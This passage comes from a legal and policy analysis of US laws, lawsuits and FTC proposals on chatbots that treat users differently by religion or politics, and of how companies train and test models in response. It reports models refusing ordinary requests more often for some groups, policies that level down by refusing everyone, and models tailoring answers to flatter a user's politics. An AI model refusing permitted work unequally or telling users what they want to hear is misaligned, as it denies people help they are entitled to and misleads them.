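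Both clauses mainly addressed unequal treatment. A model that gave all Texans the same left-leaning account of tax policy would not have violated either one, unless its maker had intentionally interfered with people's ability to express their own views.

The act keeps little of this. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's rights under the US Constitution, which could include freedom of speech. But the Constitution mostly restrains governments, and the act states that this section creates no new rights. A private company's chatbot does not usually violate a Republican's constitutional rights by refusing to help him. The section could matter if a company built a system to help a Texas county deny services to the sheriff's political opponents.

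Texas cities can't fill the gap with their own AI rules, because the act overrides local rules on the use of AI. A general city ordinance against discrimination by businesses might still apply to a chatbot, since it isn't a rule about AI.

### Colorado's 2024 act and the case against it

Colorado had taken almost the opposite approach. Its 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". That term included unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment, and nobody would have had to prove intent. The act listed religion, but not politics, as a protected trait.

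The act covered systems that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and healthcare. A typical case would have been a hiring model that marked down applicants from Muslim charities, rather than a chatbot that refused to write a poem for a Muslim user. The act concerned unequal treatment and unequal effects, and barely touched the slant of a chatbot's answers.

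xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nevertheless challenged it as a law about opinions. It sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, making six constitutional claims. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, the company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that the law would force it to change its training data and system prompts to fit the state's views. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists the other grounds as due process, equal protection and the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states.

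The speech argument would be stronger against a law that dictated what Grok, xAI's chatbot, writes about race or religion. When an employer uses a model to rank applicants, the output is a decision about a person, and courts have long let states forbid discrimination in such decisions. xAI could reply that it trains one model for both purposes, so changing how the model ranks applicants would also change how it responds in conversation. That is technically plausible, since the side effects of training can spread widely, but accepting it as a legal defense would let any company escape hiring rules by using the same model for conversation.

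On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case with an equal protection claim. It argued that Colorado's requirement to prevent unintentional differences between groups defined by traits such as race and sex pushes companies to treat people differently because of those traits. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". According to Squire Patton Boggs, this was the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order on such laws.

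The argument about the exemption is more promising, because a state that permits a company to favour one racial group needs a very strong justification, and American courts now accept few. The argument about unintentional effects would also threaten older laws, since Title VII has long included disparate impact. It is also easy to overstate for AI, because a developer that finds that its model scores Muslim applicants lower can often retrain it to ignore the mention of a mosque, without treating anyone better because of their religion.

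No court appears to have decided either argument. On 27 April a magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the act until the court ruled on an injunction request that xAI had not yet filed. Companies also could not be penalised for anything they did up to 14 days after that ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) allowed for legislators replacing the act first. xAI would have 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new law to file its request or amend its complaint, HR Dive (2026) reports.

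### What Colorado kept

The legislature passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, in May 2026. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, the bill removed developers' and deployers' duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and their duty to report to the attorney general. Deployers also no longer have to run risk management programmes or assess their systems' impact.

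The new act mainly requires a company to make disclosures to a person when it has used automated technology in an important decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. Many industries are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must write detailed rules before it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

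These rights don't depend on unequal treatment, but they could help someone discover it. Suppose a landlord's software rejects a woman after reading an email in which she mentions her church. She would learn from the disclosure that software was involved, but not that religion was the reason. A lawyer could then ask for the model and prompt and test them. She would still bring her claim under ordinary housing discrimination law.

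EPIC noted that removing the disputed provisions might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. The attacks on Colorado continued even after the state repealed its original regulations. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a new federal proposal that used Colorado as its main example.

### The FTC's deception theory

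That proposal came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. In his December order, Trump had told the agency to explain how federal law applies to state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement and gave the public until 31 July to comment.

The theory rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. For decades the FTC has treated a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The proposal applies that test to AI in a few steps:

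1. AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that their systems are good at solving problems and answering questions.
2. Reasonable consumers therefore expect a system to aim for accuracy and objectivity.
3. A company that steers its system towards an ideological goal, without telling them, defeats that expectation.
4. The company has then deceived its customers, whatever its motive.

Obeying a state law is no excuse under the FTC's proposal, part of which is reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing that its system puts other aims ahead of what they asked for or would expect. The disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change those expectations, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough, according to Consumer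 Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) says ordinary mistakes don't violate Section 5 on their own, though a company could still deceive people by understating how often its system is wrong. It also says blocking illegal content raises no issue.

The theory mainly addresses slanted answers. It typically targets a developer that trains a model to change facts to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices", and such a model would mislead a Baptist and an atheist equally.

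It could still reach political tailoring. When GPT-5.5 gives liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion, each user may think everyone gets the same answer. If he asked for an impartial answer, the model has followed an aim he neither requested nor expected. But sycophancy is usually a by-product of training and serves no ideology. A company's motive may be irrelevant to deception, but the FTC would have to decide whether a company "steers" a model by failing to notice what the model has learned.

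A refusal is harder to describe as deceptive, because the user can see that the system refused him, though he can't see that it answered someone else. If the company had advertised equal treatment, the FTC could challenge the advertisement without the new statement, since false advertising already violates Section 5.

### Objections from several directions

The broadest attack is in the *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). The three advocacy groups argue that a model has no natural, unaltered state from which a developer could depart, because post-training always means choosing which answers to prefer. A model can get an individual fact wrong, but they think its behaviour as a whole, like a search engine's ranking, can't meaningfully be called accurate or inaccurate.

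They also compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to report without an ideological aim or print a permanent warning on every issue. They argue that the FTC has taken one side of a political dispute by singling out "equity", and that a later commission could use the same power to police what models say about vaccines or climate change. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, similarly write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

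The argument about the missing baseline is convincing for slant. To show that a model's account of American history is ideologically distorted, the FTC would need an undistorted account to compare it with. The argument is much weaker for unequal treatment, because the answer another user received is the baseline. If a model writes secure code for one customer and insecure code for another, the difference is clear without settling a political argument. A narrower proposal about undisclosed differences between users would have avoided many of the constitutional problems.

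Free-market groups objected too. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that state AI laws are a problem. It counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related proposals, most in the states, and points out that companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model, so the strictest large state can set the rules for everyone. But it argues that the FTC should address only state laws that burden interstate trade and should stay out of "algorithmic speech policing".

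Sayyed (2026) accepts more of the theory, including the rule that motive is irrelevant and the demand for prominent disclosures. He objects that the FTC assumes, without evidence of what consumers understand, that the whole industry makes the same implied promise. This is a practical problem for the FTC because someone who chooses a chatbot that advertises a Catholic worldview does not expect it to be neutral about the Pope.

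Consumer advocates worry about the proposal's effect on companies trying to obey discrimination law. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to remove bias as ideological and deceptive. The FTC's own summary is narrower, covering only undisclosed ideological aims. Still, the proposal gives a lender that adjusted its model after finding that it scored Jewish applicants lower reason to worry that the change could be seen as pursuing "equity" rather than fixing a fault. A developer that stops its chatbot from refusing to help Muslims with cover letters has less to fear, because the change doesn't suppress an accurate answer.

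### Whether the FTC can override state law

The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides state laws that would force companies to deceive people. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* reports the FTC's complaint that Colorado's act makes AI companies responsible when customers use their products with discriminatory results. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) confirms that the FTC is objecting to the revised act. On the FTC's account, developers in Colorado still have to worry about how deployers use their models, even without the old duty of care.

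Liability of that kind may push a developer to change its model, but it doesn't require deception. Under the FTC's exception for disclosure, a developer could adjust its model to comply with Colorado law, tell users prominently that it had done so, and satisfy both governments. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) had argued in March that Section 5 doesn't expressly displace state law, and that state rules on deceptive practices are valid unless they can't coexist with the federal law.

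The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has no legal force yet. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC reads the existing statute. The FTC would still have to bring a case and prove that a company had misled consumers before it could punish the company, and it would have to persuade a court before it could displace Colorado's act.

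### What the federal government buys

The government has more freedom when it is the customer. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

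The order lists several ideas as distortions, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say it would be viewpoint discrimination for the government to apply that list to private customers. They concede that applying it to the government's own purchases may well be lawful, because a government can generally choose which speech to pay for.

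The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Agencies must require compliance with the two principles in their contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from the seller, such as a policy on acceptable use and a summary of how the model works, and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. Under the order, a company that doesn't fix a breach can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, circulated a draft clause that would also stop a contractor's model from refusing work because of the company's discretionary policies.

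The order targets slanted answers, and it is unclear how it applies when a model treats individual users differently. A model that refused to help Republican employees would hardly be nonpartisan. But a model that shifted its answers right for a conservative and left for a liberal might comply, because each user's own words had prompted the political judgment.

Users can't enforce these contract terms, because the contract is between the agency and the seller. They might have a better claim against the agency itself. The First Amendment would apply directly if a benefits office's chatbot refused to help someone because they had criticised the president, but not if ChatGPT refused to help them at home.

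### State inquiries and bills in Congress

State attorneys general can investigate slant under their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He demanded internal records and suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting their chatbots as neutral. He didn't allege that the chatbots gave Republican and Democratic users different rankings. A ranking of presidents is also an opinion, so the speech defence would be strongest against a penalty for it.

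In March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress for a national AI policy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the document makes two different demands. One is that AI not "silence or censor lawful expression or dissent". If Congress wrote this into a law binding companies, it could support a claim by a user whom a chatbot refused because of his politics. The other is that people have a remedy when federal agencies try to dictate what AI platforms tell them, which would protect the company from the government.

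A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released the same month addresses unequal treatment more directly. It would require independent audits of high-risk AI systems for discrimination by political affiliation, which no federal civil rights statute for private businesses now covers. Auditors would need paired-prompt tests to detect such discrimination, not just questions about the model's own views.

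## How legal risk shapes training and product choices

A company whose model refuses some believers or partisans more often than others can respond in several ways. It can retrain the model, keep users' beliefs out of the input, refuse whole topics, sell different versions in different places, warn users, or do nothing. A simple way to predict what it will do is to assume that it picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

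C = F + p × q × R

Here, p is the probability that someone brings a claim, q is the chance that the company then loses, R is what it would have to pay, and F is the cost of the change, including any loss of quality or customers.

Suppose a company faces a possible award of $12 million, as in the earlier California example, and estimates a 10% chance of being sued (p) and a 20% chance of losing if sued (q). Doing nothing has an expected cost of $240,000, so a fix that removed the risk would be worth buying at $200,000 but not at $300,000. If defending the case also costs $1 million, win or lose, the expected cost of doing nothing rises to $340,000. The $300,000 fix is then worth buying, so the company may change its product even though a claim would probably fail.

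A company that cared only about expected cost would rank problems by legal exposure, which may have little to do with their size. In the POLI-SHIFT tests, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5's refusal rate varied more with users' politics than with their race. White users had the highest rate of any racial group, at 22.0% compared with 17.9% overall. The company might correct that racial difference first, because section 1981 covers race in contracts across the United States, while only a few places protect conservatives from discrimination based on their politics.

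### Training a model to ignore who is asking

The most direct fix is to retrain the model so that the identity signal stops changing its answers. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when its answers are poor. A developer can add a penalty for treating paired prompts differently:

L = T + λ × D(x, x′)

T is the ordinary task loss, x is a request, x′ is the same request with a different identity signal, and D is the distance between the model's two answers. The developer runs both versions and adjusts the weights to bring the answers closer. λ sets how much sameness matters compared with quality, and setting it to zero removes the penalty. If λ is very high, the model can do best by refusing everybody, because the distance between identical refusals is zero.

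Garg, Perot and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019). Software for detecting abusive comments had rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. Penalising the difference between the scores for such pairs reduced the problem without making the software less accurate overall. However, that software produced a single score, and the difference between two long answers is much harder to measure.

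If D compares only the chance of a refusal, the penalty would not address insecure code or political tailoring, but if it compares every word, it punishes harmless differences such as a warmer greeting. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets a standard between these two, under which a model may mirror the user's tone, but the slant of a question should not affect its reasoning, its facts or which points it covers.

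The penalty also works only for the signals that the developer varied in training. A model trained on pairs that say "I am Muslim" might still treat a user differently for mentioning Friday prayers.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes using such a penalty in its main post on political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which rewards a model for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This addresses how Claude comes across, not whether it treats users alike, since a model could sound neutral in every answer and still refuse conservatives more often.

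### When a different answer is the better one

Full invariance would make the model worse for the people the penalty was meant to protect. If an observant Jewish user asks for a dinner menu for six, a good answer leaves out pork and shellfish and doesn't serve meat with dairy. The penalty would push the model to give her the same menu as everyone else, either by ignoring her dietary laws or by making everyone's menu kosher. The same problem arises when a Muslim asks how to fit a work trip around prayers, or a Hindu asks whether a medicine's capsule contains beef gelatine.

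A developer can limit the penalty to requests where belief shouldn't matter, such as sorting a spreadsheet, debugging code or writing a cover letter. Someone then has to decide which requests qualify, and many are hard to classify. A Muslim who asks about mortgages may want one that avoids interest, or may just want the cheapest. Assuming the first would repeat the mistake of the older model that told a Muslim user that flipping houses was unethical and didn't do the calculation. Asking which kind the user wants would usually be better than guessing.

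Another approach is to compare how well each answer serves its user:

D(x, x′) = |Q(x) − Q(x′)|

Q is a grader's score for the quality of the answer. A kosher menu for one user and a pork roast for another could both get full marks, so training would not penalize the difference. Scoring quality is closer to what most discrimination laws require, since liability usually depends on whether someone was worse off. The score also depends heavily on the grader. If the grader is a language model that gives lower scores to answers mentioning Islam, training will build that prejudice into the new model.

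### Hiding beliefs, regional versions and warnings

A company can instead remove the trait before it reaches the model, by keeping religion out of stored memories or stripping it from customer records. A bank, for example, has no need to give its help desk's model the name of the church a customer donates to. Removing the trait is cheap, a deployer can do it without the developer's help, and it also reduces the company's exposure under the GDPR.

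Filtering out signs of a user's beliefs works less well when the request itself reveals the belief. A letter asking for time off for Eid has to mention Eid. A filter that deleted every reference to a mosque from job applications would also delete an applicant's three years as a mosque's treasurer, which might be her best qualification. Users who asked the system to remember that they keep kosher would have good reason to be annoyed if it discarded that information.

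Regional versions let a company follow each place's law without changing the product everywhere. A company can do this cheaply with a different system prompt for each place, but training separate models is expensive. Regional versions also have a legal drawback. Suppose a company stops its chatbot from refusing conservatives in Seattle, where the law protects political ideology, but leaves the Dallas version alone. If a Texas claimant later relies on a law that does cover him, the Seattle version is evidence that the company knew about the problem and had a working fix.

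A company could warn users, at almost no cost, that answers may vary with what they reveal about themselves. The warning might help defend against a claim that the company had deceived its customers, but not against a discrimination claim, just as a restaurant could not defend serving Christians first by posting a sign about it. The warning would also show that the company knew its answers could vary in this way.

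In most of the United States, the law gives users no claim over a general chatbot's political refusals, so doing nothing about them is the cheapest legal option.

### Two ways to close the same gap

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured refusal rates for Haiku of 25.5% for conservatives, 16.2% for liberals and 11.9% for politically neutral users. A developer that wanted equal rates for conservatives and liberals could refuse liberals more often, refuse conservatives less often, or lower both groups' rates to 11.9%.

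| Policy | Conservatives refused | Liberals refused | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 127,500 | 81,000 | – |
| Everyone at 25.5% | 127,500 | 127,500 | +46,500 |
| Everyone at 16.2% | 81,000 | 81,000 | −46,500 |
| Everyone at 11.9% | 59,500 | 59,500 | −89,500 |

Refusing 25.5% of requests from each group is levelling down, which removes a difference by treating everyone as badly as the worse-treated group. Conservatives get no more answers than before, and 46,500 requests from liberals are now refused.

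Discrimination law generally accepts any of the three. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of running them for Black and white swimmers together. Austria gave members of four churches a paid holiday on Good Friday, and in *Cresco Investigation v Achatzi* (2019) the EU's Court of Justice held that this discriminated against everyone else. Until Austria changed its law, employers had to give the paid day off to any worker who asked for it. Austria then abolished the special holiday.

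Levelling down, which means achieving equal treatment by treating some people worse, is not always lawful. The US Equal Pay Act forbids employers to equalise men's and women's wages by cutting anyone's pay, but the main laws on services to customers have no similar rule. Levelling down can also create a new claim where the law covers unequal effects. For example, a ban on questions about ritual slaughter applies to all users but could affect Jewish and Muslim users more than others.

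Discrimination law seldom decides between the options, so other liabilities matter more. People sue over what a chatbot wrote, such as defamation or dangerous advice, much more often than over what it declined to write. Suppose each of the 46,500 extra answers earns the company one cent, for a total of $465, and a lawsuit over a bad answer would cost $1 million. If the chance that these answers lead to one such lawsuit is above about 1 in 2,150, the company's lawyers would rather have the chatbot refuse. Character.AI, facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, ended open-ended chats for all users under 18 in November 2025.

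The calculation changes if refusals drive customers away. If just 24 people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would lose more than $465 in the first month. Companies that compete on helpfulness therefore have a commercial reason to refuse less often, except where a single answer could do serious harm.

For some requests, levelling down by refusing all users may be the better policy. Anthropic says that it has trained models to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without giving personal opinions. Under that policy, Haiku should not have rated political positions for so many users in the POLI-SHIFT tests. Refusing everyone does little damage when the request is for the model's opinion, though it would do a lot if users were asking for a cover letter.

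### Whether it pays to test

A company can't choose between these options until it knows that its model treats users differently, and testing for this carries a legal risk. A claimant's lawyer can demand the test results, and a company that found a difference and released the model anyway looks worse to a judge than one that never tested.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model treats two groups differently. A test would cost $50,000 and a fix $200,000. If there is a difference, the chance of a claim is 10% and the award would be $12 million. Under a law that requires intent, the company's chance of losing is 20% if it never tested and 50% if it tested and did nothing. Under a law based on effects, the chance is 60% either way. The expected costs, leaving out legal fees, are:

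| Company's choice | Law requires intent | Law based on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| Test and fix any difference | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Test and ignore any difference | $350,000 | $410,000 |

These numbers are invented, and awards in effects cases are usually smaller, but the pattern holds for a wide range of figures. Not testing can be the cheapest choice under a law that requires intent, while a law based on effects rewards a company for testing if it acts on the results. In both columns, the worst choice is to test and then ignore the results.

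Legislators can encourage companies to test their systems for discrimination by protecting those that do. Texas gives companies a defence for violations they discover through testing, though the final text dropped the duty to fix them. Congress added a better version for lenders to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1996. Claimants and regulators generally can't obtain the results of a lender's voluntary self-test if the lender is correcting any likely violations it found. The rule covers tests that create new information, such as sending pairs of mystery shoppers to a branch. A paired-prompt test of a bank's loan chatbot looks very similar, although no court appears to have held that the rule covers one.

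Other companies can ask their lawyers to commission the tests and then claim legal privilege. Privilege protects what the lawyers and the company say to each other, but not the underlying facts, and a claimant can still run a new test.

It is also becoming harder for developers to remain unaware that their systems treat users differently. Anyone can send paired prompts to a public chatbot, and POLI-SHIFT reports results for Haiku and Llama 4 Scout by name. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that read the POLI-SHIFT results and then cancelled its own tests would risk facing a similar argument. In the EU, the AI Act will require developers of hiring and credit systems to look for bias from December 2027.

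### When one rule pushes against another

Laws against discriminatory effects give a company a reason to track results by group, but laws against intentional discrimination make it legally risky to adjust answers by group. A company can avoid this conflict by correcting a filter for everyone, not just for the group the filter burdens.

Invariance training is also fairly safe under both kinds of law. The penalty is the same whichever user got the worse answer, though developers do use religious labels to build the paired prompts, so a critic could say they are training the model with religion in mind. Because the training doesn't aim to give any group a particular share of anything, it is hard to attack on the ground the Justice Department used against Colorado's old act. But it can't correct an unequal effect that arises because two groups ask for different things.

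Records that a company keeps to meet state duties could be used against it under the FTC's proposed deception theory. For example, if a lender wrote a memo to show a state regulator how it had reduced discrimination, the FTC could cite that memo as evidence of ideological steering. A careful lawyer would have the engineers record the fault they corrected, such as a score that fell when an applicant mentioned a synagogue, and how the correction affected accuracy.

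The conflict between Chinese content law and foreign equality law is harder to manage on paper. CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that training a model to avoid Falun Gong as a subject can also affect ordinary work for Falun Gong customers, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the same behaviour. China's interim measures apply only in the mainland, so a developer could put as many of the restrictions as possible into filters on its Chinese service, or train a separate model for export. The filters would be cheaper, but a model without trained-in restrictions would be more likely to produce forbidden text when a filter failed. A developer whose main market and regulator are both in China has little reason to take that risk for foreign users who are unlikely to sue it.

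### What companies test and publish

Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might consist of requests to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. A second model grades whether the two answers are equally detailed and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

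Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with its judgments on even-handedness 92% of the time. People doing a similar task agreed only 85% of the time, though the models' higher agreement could reflect a shared bias.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came mainly from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user of something.

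OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults, which include dismissing the user's view, amplifying it and refusing without a valid reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. That estimate includes answers on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets, and a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100,000 biased answers per billion.

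Both evaluations change the request but not who the user is, so a model could write equally good essays for and against gun control, score 100%, and still refuse to write either one for someone who had mentioned voting Republican. A charged question does hint at the asker's politics, and Anthropic says its prompts include ways that users with different leanings might ask for help. But the hint changes along with the request, so a tester can't tell which one the model reacted to.

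The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal questions distorted its models' answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel, who changed only the stated identity, found the larger shift for Republicans. A good result on slanted questions is therefore weak evidence that a model treats different users alike.

Anthropic's system card includes another bias test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, on which Mythos 5.1 did well. Its questions are about characters in short scenes, such as which of two book club organisers was forgetful. The test measures stereotypes about groups, and it also does not vary anything about the user.

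OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users whose names suggested different genders and races. The same method would work for comparing answers to users who state different religions or political parties.

Developers also leave much of the decision about even-handedness to their customers. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's even-handedness standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own views, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic found that the system prompt can noticeably change how even-handed a model is, so a deployer that writes its own prompt can't rely on the developer's published score and needs to run its own test.

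OpenAI's written rules favour using what a model knows about the user, within limits. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says models should understand people's intentions and values, beyond the literal instruction. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what a user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the model should adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Under that guidance, ChatGPT could suggest a kosher menu to a user who keeps kosher, but should not assume that every Jewish user does.

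OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* makes a similar promise about personalisation settings, which are meant to change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. Timoneda's result for GPT-5.5 on abortion suggests that communication style and content are hard to separate on questions about values.

### Reputation, government contracts and liability

There is little direct evidence that this work is a response to legal risk. No public record appears to show a developer changing how it trains a language model because a user sued, or threatened to sue, over unequal treatment based on religion or politics.

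The closest documented cases involve other kinds of legal claims. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements. It agreed to retire one targeting tool and build a system that reduces differences in sex and estimated race between an advertisement's target audience and the people who see it. So discrimination law can change a machine-learning system, at least when the government sues under a statute that clearly applies. In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation after its chatbot falsely said he had taken part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI.

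Reputational damage has sometimes prompted product changes faster than a lawsuit could. In February 2024, users mocked Google's Gemini for historically absurd pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. Within days, Google stopped all users from generating images of people with Gemini.

Government contracts are another plausible motive. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) discussed OpenAI's results alongside the July 2025 executive order against "woke" AI in government, and noted that companies did not know how to comply with it. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's evaluation to the new purchasing rules and to a political climate in which complaints of bias can hurt a business. The timing fits, since OpenAI published its results 11 weeks after the order and Anthropic published its evaluation after 16. But Anthropic had been training models on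 its political traits since early 2024 and publishing bias assessments since February 2025, so the order can't have started that work, though it may well have encouraged Anthropic to publicise it.

The design of the tests is better evidence of the companies' motives than the timing. A company worried about discrimination claims would want to know whether its model answers a Muslim and a Christian, or a Republican and a Democrat, the same way. The political evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic have published instead test whether the model praises one party more than the other. A company worried about headlines and federal buyers would care about that, because a journalist can show it with two screenshots. Either company may have privately tested whether its model treats users differently, and if it found a difference, its lawyers would have had good reason to advise against publishing the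 result.
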